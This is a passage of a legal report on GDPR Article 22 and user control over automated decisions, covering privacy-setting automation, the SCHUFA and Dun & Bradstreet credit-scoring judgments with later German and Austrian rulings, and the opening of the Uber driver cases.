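# User control over automated decisions under GDPR Article 22, and how systems that decide privacy settings preserve or erode it

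## The rights the GDPR gives, and the privacy decisions that software can make

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's general law on personal data. It gives rights to the person the data is about (the data subject) and places duties on whoever decides why and how to process the data (the controller). Article 22 restricts decisions that machines make without human involvement when those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. In most of the cases where it allows them, the person can ask a human at the controller to review the decision. Software now also makes a different kind of decision, the privacy choices that the GDPR largely assumes people make themselves. It sets app permissions, answers cookie banners and sends refusals to websites.

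Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank's software scores the application and refuses it within seconds, and no employee sees it. That evening she installs a weather app. Her phone predicts from her answers to similar requests that she would agree to share her location, and gives it to the app without asking her.

The bank applies its own criteria to make a decision about her and its own money, whereas the phone decides on her behalf whether to share her location with the app's developer, a choice that was hers to make. She may welcome the help. The bank may judge her wrongly or unfairly, while the phone may share something she would have kept private, and she may never notice.

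Article 22 grew out of cases like the bank's. In recital 71, part of the preamble that explains the rule, the European Union (2016) gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. In both, an organisation decides about an applicant. The provisions on consent, objection and default settings are more obviously relevant to the phone. The European Union states their aim in recital 7: "Natural persons should have control of their own personal data."

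### Consent, objection, information and defaults

A controller may process personal data only on one of the six grounds in Article 6, of which consent is the best known. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), an overview first published in 2019, illustrates two others with a pizzeria. The pizzeria may give a customer's address to the delivery person because it cannot perform the contract otherwise. It may also post her a new menu later on the ground of its legitimate interests, provided that her own interests do not outweigh them. The ground determines how the customer can refuse. She can withdraw consent, and she can object to processing that rests on legitimate interests. Neither right lets her order a delivery while keeping her address from the delivery person, because that disclosure rests on the contract.

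Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's wishes, by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes therefore do not count as consent, and neither does agreement to something as vague as the use of data "for commercial purposes". Consent to a take-it-or-leave-it offer will often not count as freely given. Under Article 7, the controller must be able to prove that the data subject consented, and must keep a written request for consent clearly apart from other matters.

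Article 7(3) lets the data subject withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. Processing that took place before the withdrawal remains lawful. A user who agrees on Monday to share her location and withdraws consent on Tuesday can still ask the developer to erase Monday's data under Article 17, if the developer has no other legal ground for keeping them.

The GDPR requires *explicit* consent for some purposes but does not define the term. Morel and Fischer-Hübner (2023) list three such cases in *Automating privacy decisions*: the use of sensitive data, certain transfers of data outside the EU, and automated decisions under Article 22. The usual test comes from *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The data subject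 must give an express statement of consent, for instance in writing, whereas ordinary consent needs only a clear affirmative act.

Article 21 gives data subjects a right to object when the controller relies on a public task or on legitimate interests. The data subject must give grounds relating to her particular situation. The controller must then stop processing her data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims. She can object to direct marketing without giving grounds, and the controller must then stop using her data for it. Under Article 21(5), users of online services may also object "by automated means using technical specifications", so a browser or another program can send the objection for them. Hoofnagle and colleagues connect this clause with Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to track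 the user. The articles on consent contain no matching clause, and this difference matters a good deal when software answers for people.

Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to inform the data subject without being asked, and Article 15 lets the data subject request the information. A controller that takes Article 22 decisions must disclose that fact and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Loan applicants need this information because, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, a customer whom a bank's website turns down cannot see the reason, let alone whether the system turns down a disproportionate share of women.

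The Dun & Bradstreet case, one of the credit-scoring judgments, concerned how much the controller has to explain. There is also some doubt about when the duty to explain arises. Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decisions under Article 22, and *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) notes that this leaves it unclear whether all the limits of Article 22 apply too, though the paper takes the view that they do not. If they do, the woman has a firm claim to an explanation of the phone's logic only if granting a permission counts as an Article 22 decision. She would still have her general right to learn who holds her data and for what purpose.

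Article 25 requires data protection by default, which means that the controller processes only the data each purpose needs unless the person chooses otherwise. The standard example is a social media profile, which must not start out as public. Morel and Fischer-Hübner describe this duty as the "highest privacy protection" by default, which goes somewhat beyond what Article 25 requires. It ties the default to the purpose, so a navigation app may process location from the start because it cannot navigate without it.

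Cookies also fall under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. Its Article 5(3) requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device or reads information from it, except when the service strictly needs to. An advertising company therefore cannot skip consent by claiming legitimate interests, as it might try to do under the GDPR alone. Websites show cookie banners because of this rule, and a click on the banner is valid only if it meets the GDPR's definition of consent.

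### Article 22: origin and text

Article 22 traces back to the data protection law that France enacted in January 1978, the final text of which is the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). The law barred courts from basing any assessment of human conduct on an automated profile, and barred public authorities and private bodies from basing one solely on such a profile. It also gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The European Union (1995) took up the idea in Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive, the GDPR's predecessor.

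In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) finds two worries in the European Commission's drafting papers for Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. One was that people lose the chance to influence a decision when an institution looks only at the data held about them, their "data shadow". The other was that human decision-makers may defer to a computer's result because it appears objective. Article 15 was hardly used in practice. Hoofnagle and colleagues thought it plausible that Article 22 of the GDPR would be hardly used either, though they wrote before the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a case on credit scoring.

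This section describes the four paragraphs of Article 22 as the EU adopted them in 2016. The United Kingdom has since rewritten its own version, and Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

Article 22 gives the data subject a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. One of the questions in the SCHUFA case was whether this is a prohibition or a right that she must invoke. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* follows the legal scholars Mendoza and Bygrave in dividing the rule into four conditions: there is a decision, it is based solely on the processing, the processing is automated, and the effect is legal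 or similarly significant. The right applies only if all four conditions are met, which is why Bygrave likened the 1995 version of the rule to a house of cards.

"Decision" is the easiest of these terms to meet. Bygrave reads the word in the old text as covering any stance towards a person that is likely to guide what the decision-maker does next, whatever the organisation calls it. A program's response can qualify, either because its logical steps sufficiently resemble human reasoning or because the person responsible for programming it remains the decision-maker.

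The word "solely" narrows the rule more. Article 22 does not apply if a bank employee really considers the case before refusing a loan on a system's recommendation, but it does apply if the employee merely signs off whatever the system produces. Bygrave's test is whether a person actively exercises any real influence on the outcome.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties, as when an authority decides on a pension. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. Refusing credit is one, and data protection authorities have suggested that a personalised price could be another if it is high enough to shut a person out of the market. During the drafting of the 1995 directive, the Commission thought that sending a commercial brochure to a computer-selected list of people did not affect them enough. Bygrave thought that even an insult to dignity might sometimes be enough if a considerable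 number of other people would find the person's reaction reasonable.

Article 22(1) differs from the 1995 directive in two ways that matter for privacy decisions. The directive covered only processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness or conduct. Bygrave inferred that it did not cover a cash machine's refusal to pay out from an empty account, but did cover a refusal based on an automated analysis of the customer's payment history. Article 22(1) no longer states this condition, although recital 71 still describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects". The article could therefore arguably cover software that acts on data without evaluating the person. However, the new word "similarly" narrows its scope by requiring any non-legal effect to be comparable in significance to a legal one.

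The loan refusal meets all four conditions. The location grant probably meets three. Whether letting one weather app learn a person's location has a significant enough effect to meet the fourth depends on where she goes and who receives the data.

Under Article 22(2), paragraph 1 does not apply if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if it is based on the data subject's explicit consent. The directive already had versions of the first two exceptions, and the GDPR added the third. Hoofnagle and colleagues regard the contract exception as covering, for example, an insurer that uses software to decide whether to insure an applicant and on what terms. That is a generous reading, since insurers have long assessed applicants by hand and Hoofnagle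 and colleagues insist elsewhere in the same article that "necessary" means genuinely necessary.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the controller to protect the data subject's interests by suitable measures, including at least the rights to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view, and to contest the decision. The usual example is a telephone line to an employee who can reconsider a refusal. Where a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards instead. Ireland's Data Protection Commission blurs this difference in its public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, by writing that suitable measures "may include" the three rights, whichever exception applies, although they are a minimum for contract and consent.

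The safeguards entitle a person to a review, but not to a particular result. Bygrave wrote of the 1995 right that a successful objection obliged the controller to examine its criteria critically, but not to change them. Paragraph 3 also does not let people opt out beforehand, though they commonly think it does. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on privacy regulation, cites a study by Kaushik and colleagues in which many participants believed that they could refuse automated decisions in advance. At least under these two exceptions, people can only challenge a decision after the machine has made it. This can be a real remedy for a refused loan, since the bank can still lend the money. It works poorly for a disclosure of location, because the app already has the data by the time a human reviews the decision.

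Under Article 22(4), the decisions that paragraph 2 permits may not be based on special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The only exceptions are when the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. A contract alone is therefore not enough. Hoofnagle and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the ban applies when a system uses innocuous data, such as a postcode, as a proxy for ethnic origin.

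### Privacy decisions by kind and by level of automation

Article 22 classifies decisions by their effect and by whether a human is involved. These criteria don't distinguish a phone that grants a permission from a browser extension that accepts cookies, though the law treats those two acts quite differently. Morel and Fischer-Hübner separate them by asking what type of choice is being made and how much of it the software makes. They start from the problem that people face more privacy decisions than they can handle, and cite an estimate that reading privacy policies would take a user over 200 hours a year.

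They distinguish four kinds of privacy decision. A *permission* is a technical setting that a system enforces, such as an app's access to the camera. A *preference* is a stated wish about how one's data is used, which the recipient may be free to ignore. *Consent* has its GDPR meaning. The fourth kind, which they call "reject", covers refusing or withdrawing consent, using the right to object, and opting out of marketing messages. This report uses "refusal" for all of these.

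Each decision can be manual, semi-automated or fully automated. In a semi-automated decision, the software proposes or prompts and the user confirms. In a fully automated decision, the software acts without confirmation.

| Privacy decision | Manual | Semi-automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The user sets an app's access when installing it | A privacy assistant recommends settings and the user accepts or changes them | The phone grants or denies access on the basis of the user's past choices |
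| Preference | The user switches on Do Not Track in a browser | An assistant warns that a nearby device's data policy conflicts with the user's wishes | Software revises the stated wishes as the user's behaviour changes |
| Consent | The user fills in a consent form | The service asks again, in context, when it wants to use data for a new purpose | The browser extension "I don't care about cookies" accepts on the user's behalf |
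| Refusal | The user switches on Global Privacy Control, a browser signal against the sale or sharing of data | No specific tool; software could propose an objection for the user to confirm | The browser extension Consent-O-Matic refuses cookies where it can and otherwise leaves the banner to the user |

In the semi-automated consent listed in the table, software chooses when to ask for consent and what to show, but the user still decides whether to give it. Morel and Fischer-Hübner describe a television viewer who has agreed to profiling for programme recommendations. The provider later wants to profile the viewer's interest in adult films, which may reveal sexual preferences, and to recommend events as well. The system detects that the new use involves sensitive data and asks the viewer for explicit consent.

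Some of the boundaries are debatable, and Morel and Fischer-Hübner acknowledge that the kinds overlap. Global Privacy Control is classified as "manual" because the user turns it on, but the browser then sends the refusal to every site without asking the user again. It could also be described as one manual decision followed by thousands of automated ones. The level of automation therefore depends on whether one considers how the choice is made or how it is delivered, and how it is made probably matters more for user control.

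Morel and Fischer-Hübner also invoke Article 22 directly. They argue that users should have to switch on any fully automated feature themselves, partly because the GDPR gives them the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. But they do not test a permission or a preference against the four conditions of paragraph 1, so they assume that the article applies without showing it.

### Why consent and refusal bind when permissions and preferences may not

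Consent and refusal have legal consequences under the GDPR. A controller that relies on consent cannot lawfully process personal data without it. If the person withdraws consent, the controller can no longer rely on it for later processing. If the person objects, the controller must either stop the processing or justify continuing. These consequences do not depend on technology. A company that receives an objection by letter and keeps sending advertisements breaks the law, even if nothing in its systems prevents it.

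A permission controls an app's technical access to data. If the phone blocks access to location, the app gets no location from that source, even if the law would have allowed it. If the phone allows access, the developer still needs a legal ground under Article 6. That ground is often consent, and the user may then give both permission and consent with one tap. The ground can also be a contract. Morel and Fischer-Hübner mention a banking app that forwards account details to transfer money, where the contract provides the legal ground and the user's permission adds nothing to it in law.

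Preferences are the weakest of these decisions, because they don't block anything and don't by themselves oblige anyone to act. An early standard called P3P let users record their preferences in a form that software could read, and a companion tool, Privacy Bird, showed a green, yellow or red bird depending on whether a website's policy matched them. Users could see a mismatch but could not make the website do anything about it. P3P also required websites to publish machine-readable policies, and it was never widely adopted. Do Not Track, like P3P, lacked legal backing.

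A law can make a browser's privacy request binding without any change to the software. Global Privacy Control is a short message from the browser, much like Do Not Track, but California law requires businesses to honour it. Under the GDPR, the same signal cannot count as consent because it expresses an opt-out. It might count as an objection under Article 21(5), at least where the controller relies on legitimate interests.

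The phone of the woman with the weather app can give the app her location without settling whether the developer may lawfully use it. If the developer relies on her consent, she must give it through an affirmative act, and it is doubtful whether software can perform that act for her. The app may therefore have her location and every technical permission, but no legal ground for using it. The dispute over whether software can give consent has so far mostly concerned cookie banners.

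## Credit scoring: the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments

The bank in the opening example scored the loan applicant with its own software, but many lenders buy the score from a credit agency. The dominant agency in Germany is SCHUFA, a private company that holds records on 67.9 million people and handles about 320,000 enquiries a day, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. When an agency calculates the score and a bank then refuses the loan, it is not obvious which of them made the Article 22 decision and therefore owes the applicant a review and an explanation.

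### The refused loan

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. In July 2018 the claimant, OQ, applied for a €5,000 loan from EasyCredit, a service of the German lender TeamBank. SCHUFA sent TeamBank a score of 85.96%. It calculates such scores by grouping a person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did. If the score is read as a probability of repayment, about one in seven people like OQ would default. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan, although PPC Land reports that SCHUFA had no record of her missing a payment.

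OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse accepted this in 2020. OQ then sued the commissioner in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an Article 22 decision.

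SCHUFA's argument has some force, since a score alone is not a refusal of credit and another lender might have accepted a score of 85.96%. But if only the bank makes a decision, the applicant can't get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA does not have to explain its logic because it has made no decision, and the bank generally cannot explain it because SCHUFA has not told the bank how it calculates the score. The Court of Justice called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22.

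The Court therefore went through the conditions of Article 22(1), counting three, although Mendoza and Bygrave had counted four. A "decision" can be the result of a calculation, because recital 71 allows a decision to "include a measure" that significantly affects someone. The processing was solely automated, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. The effect was significant, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank that receives an insufficient score refuses the loan "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that an agency's automated calculation of a credit score is itself an Article 22 decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

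The second step is the weakest, because SCHUFA's automated profiling does not show that no human at the bank considered the loan. The Court looked at SCHUFA's conduct to decide whether the processing was automated and at the bank's to decide whether the effect was significant, so only the two companies together meet the conditions. This reading is based on the article's purpose and is defensible, since a lender could otherwise avoid the article by buying the automated part from another company. The drawback is that SCHUFA's legal duties now depend on what its customers do with its scores, which SCHUFA does not control and may not know.

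### A prohibition that nobody has to invoke

The Court of Justice held that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", which a person does not have to invoke individually. A company therefore may not take the decisions it covers unless one of the exceptions in paragraph 2 applies. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" certain decisions, could also have been read like the right to object in Article 21, which would have let a company automate its decisions until somebody complained.

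The Court relied on Article 22(2) and recital 71, which allow these decisions only in the listed cases. The exception for explicit consent also supports its view. If people had to invoke the right, that exception would serve little purpose, because anyone content with an automated decision would not need to object.

The difference matters most to people who do not know a score exists, since they cannot object to it. Under a prohibition, the controller has to identify an exception that applies before it starts scoring.

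It was doubtful that SCHUFA qualified for an exception to the prohibition. The Wiesbaden court considered only the exception for decisions authorised by national law, and the only candidate was paragraph 31 of the German data protection act, which regulates the use of scores but does not mention their calculation. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether that provision was enough, but said that if it was not, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and in breach of the prohibition.

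Drawing on recital 71, the Court also required any national law of this kind to provide at least the three safeguards that Article 22(3) attaches to the contract and consent exceptions. The law must comply with the GDPR's general principles, and it may not fix in advance the balance between the interests of agencies and consumers.

Germany responded with a draft paragraph 37a, meant to give scoring a firmer basis. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed this aim in February but thought the draft would not produce legal certainty, and objected in particular to an absolute ban on using address data.

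### What "draws strongly" requires, and who can prove it

The Court did not define "draws strongly". The phrase came from the Wiesbaden court's question, and elsewhere the judgment uses the phrase "determining role" to describe the score's part in the decision. The test is clearly met when a poor score leads to refusal of credit in almost all cases. Where the score has less influence, national courts have had to work out the threshold themselves.

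A low credit score can decide an application even where a high one doesn't. Suppose a bank rejects everyone who scores below 80% and carefully examines the income and savings of everyone else. The score is one of several considerations for applicants above the cutoff, but it alone decides the outcome for those below, who are the ones likely to sue. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* accordingly warns banks that using a score as a "knock-out criterion" risks triggering Article 22.

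German courts soon disagreed about how to prove that a score had a determining influence on a decision. The regional court in Leipzig held in May 2024 that an abstract risk of such influence was enough, according to PayTechLaw. In March 2025 the court in Bamberg inferred that influence from the commercial use of the score and from banks' letters. It barred SCHUFA from scoring the claimant solely by automated means and awarded €1,000 in damages. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), decided on 29 April, the court presumed that a company that pays for a score relies on it strongly, and left SCHUFA to prove otherwise. That claimant had evidence of specific refusals and won €3,000 for several infringements. SCHUFA announced appeals against all three judgments.

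Other courts asked for much more. LG München II's *Rechtmäßigkeit automatisierter Bonitätsscoreerstellung* (2025), issued twenty-five days before the Bayreuth judgment, held that a general scoring procedure does not qualify if it considers neither particular lenders nor the person's finances. The higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg demanded concrete evidence that the score had determined the decision in question. They pointed out that the Court of Justice had laid down no general presumption, and that German law also requires lenders to look at income and assets.

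This is the best argument on SCHUFA's side, because a lender that obeys the law cannot let the score decide alone. But the argument is weaker than it seems, because a bank can check an applicant's income and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The evidence the courts demanded was also hard to get, since the bank holds it.

When OQ's own case returned to Wiesbaden, the court did get evidence from the bank. In late 2025, TeamBank confirmed that it requested a SCHUFA score for every application, but described the score as one factor among many. The court found this reliance sufficient, PPC Land reports. TeamBank used a scorecard made for its EasyCredit business, which drew on past defaults on TeamBank's own loans and gave harsher predictions than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. Commissioning a special model is good evidence that a lender gives the score a lot of weight, though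 it doesn't quite show that the score decides the application.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice resolved much of the dispute on 21 October 2026, in four cases about the right to an explanation. SCHUFA had sent one claimant a letter listing all the scores it had sent out in the previous year. According to *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), the probabilities SCHUFA had reported to the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and the letter did not explain why. The higher regional court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to say more, and had thought it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the claimant.

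The Federal Court disagreed on that point. It held that a score affects someone significantly only if a third party actually bases a decision about a contract largely on it, and that the claimant in principle bears the burden of proof. But the court made that burden much lighter. If the claimant shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or an affiliate, decided against the claimant at around the same time, the court presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to rebut the presumption. The court also said that the lenders' duty to examine creditworthiness themselves does not show how much weight the score carries in practice.

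A claimant can often establish this from two documents, the bank's refusal and SCHUFA's letter listing the date of each score it sent. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, notes that the judges named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers. SCHUFA nevertheless formally won all four appeals. The cases return to Dresden, where the claimants must also redraft two requests that the judges found too vague.

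Austria's Supreme Administrative Court also requires an actual decision. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. Such companies may automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments when the score is poor. The credit agency appealed, asking whether it had to explain its logic merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, sometime" have contributed to an automated decision about him. The court agreed with the agency and annulled the lower court's judgment, because the lower court had found that scores are generally decisive for such companies but had not established that anyone had made a decision about this man.

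Both top courts thereby answered, for their own countries, the question *Enslaving the Algorithm* raised about Article 15(1)(h). Their answer was that a person can demand the logic of a score only if the score led to an Article 22 decision. But the provision requires the information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a wider duty.

Critics mainly object that someone who knows she has a poor score, and wants to understand it before she applies for a mortgage, has to apply and be turned down first. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"; Hubrig, 2026) makes this objection and warns against dismissing the October rulings as outdated merely because SCHUFA is replacing its old scoring model. SCHUFA says that it calculates one figure, the "base score", only to inform consumers and sends it to nobody else. If the Dresden court finds that this is true,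 SCHUFA need not explain the base score to consumers under this provision, even though it is the only score made for them.

Three weeks before the rulings, Janal (2026) made a broader criticism in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*. She accused most German civil courts of finding new arguments for their old case law when their task was to make EU law effective. The Federal Court's presumption partly answers her criticism because it rests on the same principle, that rights under EU law must be enforceable in practice, but it does not help people who have not yet applied.

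The requirement of an actual refusal is also hard to reconcile with the prohibition. If Article 22 applies without anyone invoking it, a company ought to be able to tell beforehand whether it applies. Yet the Federal Court treats the calculation of the score as the decision and makes its significance depend on what a bank does afterwards. SCHUFA can therefore calculate two identical scores and find out only later, if at all, which of them needed an exception.

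### Other scores and other recommendations

The SCHUFA holding covers credit agencies and scores for the ability to pay, but the reasoning extends further. A company might use software to rank job applicants for employers who reject everyone in the bottom half. The ranking evaluates personal aspects, the rejection significantly affects the applicants, and the employers cannot explain a method they have never seen. It is hard to find a reason in the judgment for treating this company differently from a credit agency.

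The argument is weaker when a single organisation both produces the recommendation and acts on it, or when little depends on the recommendation. In the first case, the organisation has all the information, so no gap opens between two companies, and the outcome depends on whether its staff really review what the software recommends. Courts have examined that question most closely in disputes between ride-hailing companies and their drivers. Software that recommends a privacy setting to a user raises both difficulties. It also raises a third, because the person relying on the recommendation is the data subject herself.

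Even where the reasoning applies, the applicant's remedy is limited, because an employee at SCHUFA can correct a score but cannot grant a loan. PayTechLaw advises banks that use the score as a knock-out criterion to offer applicants their own complaints procedure. It also reports the prevailing view among German scholars that a bank does not automatically act unlawfully by using a score that the agency calculated unlawfully. An applicant may therefore have to persuade the agency first and then the bank. According to the same advice, the score may no longer be an Article 22 decision if the bank documents an overall assessment in which the score has only a supporting role. This could lead banks to lend more fairly, or only to document their decisions better.

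### The refused phone contract

The SCHUFA judgment established who must explain a score but left open what the explanation must contain, which the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

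The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency contested the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". When CK tried to enforce the judgment, the City of Vienna decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied no further information since the judgment. She challenged that decision in the Administrative Court of Vienna.

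That court also noticed that the information the agency had given CK, including a score, showed that she had very good credit, even though the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The court suspected that the explanation was untrue and asked the Court of Justice whether CK had a right to check it.

The Vienna court had also appointed an expert, who proposed that CK receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also proposed that the agency produce a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check this information.

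### What "meaningful information about the logic involved" demands

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", which is expressed differently across the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one relevant and the Polish one important, while the English and German words can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as cumulative, so the information has to be relevant and the person has to be able to understand it.

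The Court then reasoned that the information is meant to help people use their rights under Article 22(3), which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. It held that Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it reached. Legal scholars had long argued over whether the GDPR contains such a right, because its only explicit mention of an explanation is in recital 71, which is not binding by itself. The Court found the right in the binding text of Article 15 and used the recital to interpret it.

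The agency has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. It must do this even if the system is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Suppose CK had received "score = 100 / (1 + e^−z), where z is the sum of 40 weighted inputs", followed by a table of weights. Even if every figure were correct, she would not know whether her age or her address had lost her the contract.

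For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested the simpler option of telling her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The Court wrote only that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient, so it is one acceptable method and not a requirement.

The Court answered the Vienna court's worry about false explanations less fully. CK can check her input data under the general right of access, and she can obtain the credit profile the agency sent to the phone operator. If that profile differs from what the agency told her, the agency has to explain the difference. But the Court did not give her the expert's list, and she cannot recalculate her score without the formula, so she depends on a regulator or a court to establish whether the explanation is true.

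In OQ's case, the Wiesbaden court has since required SCHUFA to rank the factors by their influence on her score and to explain how changes in her data would alter it, whether data about her neighbourhood affected it, and why 85.96% counted as a high risk. Abstract or general information is not enough, as a summary by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland also records. The judgment came more than seven years after TeamBank refused the loan, and the Hessian commissioner could still choose how to enforce it.

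The Federal Court of Justice applied a similar standard in October 2026. SCHUFA's letters had listed types of data and rated each on a scale from "++" downwards. If the score led to an Article 22 decision, SCHUFA must also explain the criteria for those ratings, how it weights the types of data against each other, and any obvious discrepancies, such as the widely differing scores for one bank. As Pfitzer explains, the court held that Article 15 gives no right to information about the scoring model's scientific reliability, so a person who learns why the model scored her badly still cannot find out how often it is wrong about people like her.

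### How courts weigh trade secrets

Agencies have an interest in secrecy because competitors could copy a published model and applicants could game it. Recital 63 of the GDPR recognises this interest, but adds that it must not lead to a refusal to provide all information.

The Court of Justice held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a competent court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and can order full or partial disclosure. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a business secret. The Court held that EU law precludes such a rule, because a member state may not decide the outcome of every case in advance.

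The agency therefore no longer decides whether its own trade secret claim succeeds, although the applicant may still never see the secret material. Five weeks after the judgment, LG München II still accepted the trade secret claim for SCHUFA's algorithm. The Wiesbaden court later let SCHUFA keep its formulas and comparison groups secret but required it to explain the influence of each factor. In the October 2026 cases, SCHUFA argued that even explaining how it weights types of data would reveal the algorithm. Rijo reports that the Federal Court rejected that as a general claim. It now seems that an agency can usually keep the exact mathematics secret but usually has to disclose the relative importance of the factors.

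### An explanation that a person could use

Suppose the woman whose bank refused her a loan writes to the agency that supplied the score. Of the two invented replies below, the first resembles the information that OQ and CK received.

> We sent your bank a score of 71.4%. We use a recognised statistical method to calculate scores from general data, past payment defaults, credit activity, credit use and length of credit history. We weight each category by its statistical relevance, and the weighting is a trade secret. Your bank alone decided on your application.

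The second gives her something to answer.

> On 3 March we sent your bank a score of 71.4%, which the bank classes as high risk. Your credit activity lowered the score most, because our records show four credit card applications since December. The length of your credit history came second, because your oldest account is eleven months old. We have no record of missed payments, which raised your score slightly. We did not use your address. With one card application instead of four, your score would have been about 84%, which the bank classes as medium risk. If an entry is wrong, or you want to tell us more about it, you can write to us and a member of staff will review the score.

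She can answer the first letter only by saying that the score seems unfair, but she can answer the second by explaining that she applied for one card and that a comparison website submitted the other three enquiries.

Several passages of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* distinguish the two letters. The first letter lists the categories of data that the agency uses for everybody, but the Court requires the agency to make clear which of the customer's own data it used. The phrase "according to its statistical relevance" is no better than the "equal weighting" that CK was told about, because it does not describe the principles actually applied in the customer's case. The sentence about one application instead of four is the kind of counterfactual that the Court suggested. The trade secret plea fails as it stands because the agency made it to the customer and not to an authority or a court. The first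 letter's last sentence repeats SCHUFA's old argument, which the 2023 judgment rejected for scores on which the bank draws strongly. The second letter's closing offer of a review comes from Article 22(3), not from the right to an explanation.

The second letter contains no formula. A competitor who collected thousands of such letters might estimate the weights, and an agency worried about this could ask a court to let it give less detail. The woman cannot check the 84% figure.

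SCHUFA went further than the second letter in April 2025, when it announced a new score built from twelve published criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors. Each criterion has a fixed number of points, so people can work out their own result. By the spring of 2026, German consumer advice centres were collecting complaints about the new score, and the consumer federation vzbv (2026) has compiled them. One person called a sharp drop "neither transparent nor justified". Another had more than €300,000 in readily available money and no debts, and received 695 points. Published criteria would let that person see how the points add up, but neither judgment obliges SCHUFA to count savings.

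## Ride-hailing drivers: when human review is real

When drivers complained that Uber's software had dismissed them, the company replied that its staff had reviewed every case. SCHUFA never made such a claim about OQ's credit score, which no employee had calculated. If Uber's claim was true, the decisions were not based "solely" on automated processing and Article 22 did not apply. The courts in Amsterdam, where Uber's Dutch company has its seat, therefore had to decide how much a reviewer must do before a decision no longer counts as solely automated.

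### What the drivers asked for

The drivers brought three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, whose parent company is Indian. Nearly all of them worked in the United Kingdom, and their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), supported them. TaxiPoint reported that the appeals involved four drivers in the Uber case about dismissals, six in the other Uber case and three in the Ola case.

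Uber had permanently closed the four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's messages to three of the drivers did not specify what they had done wrong, and Uber told all four that the decision was final. The drivers contested the closures and asked for the logic behind them.

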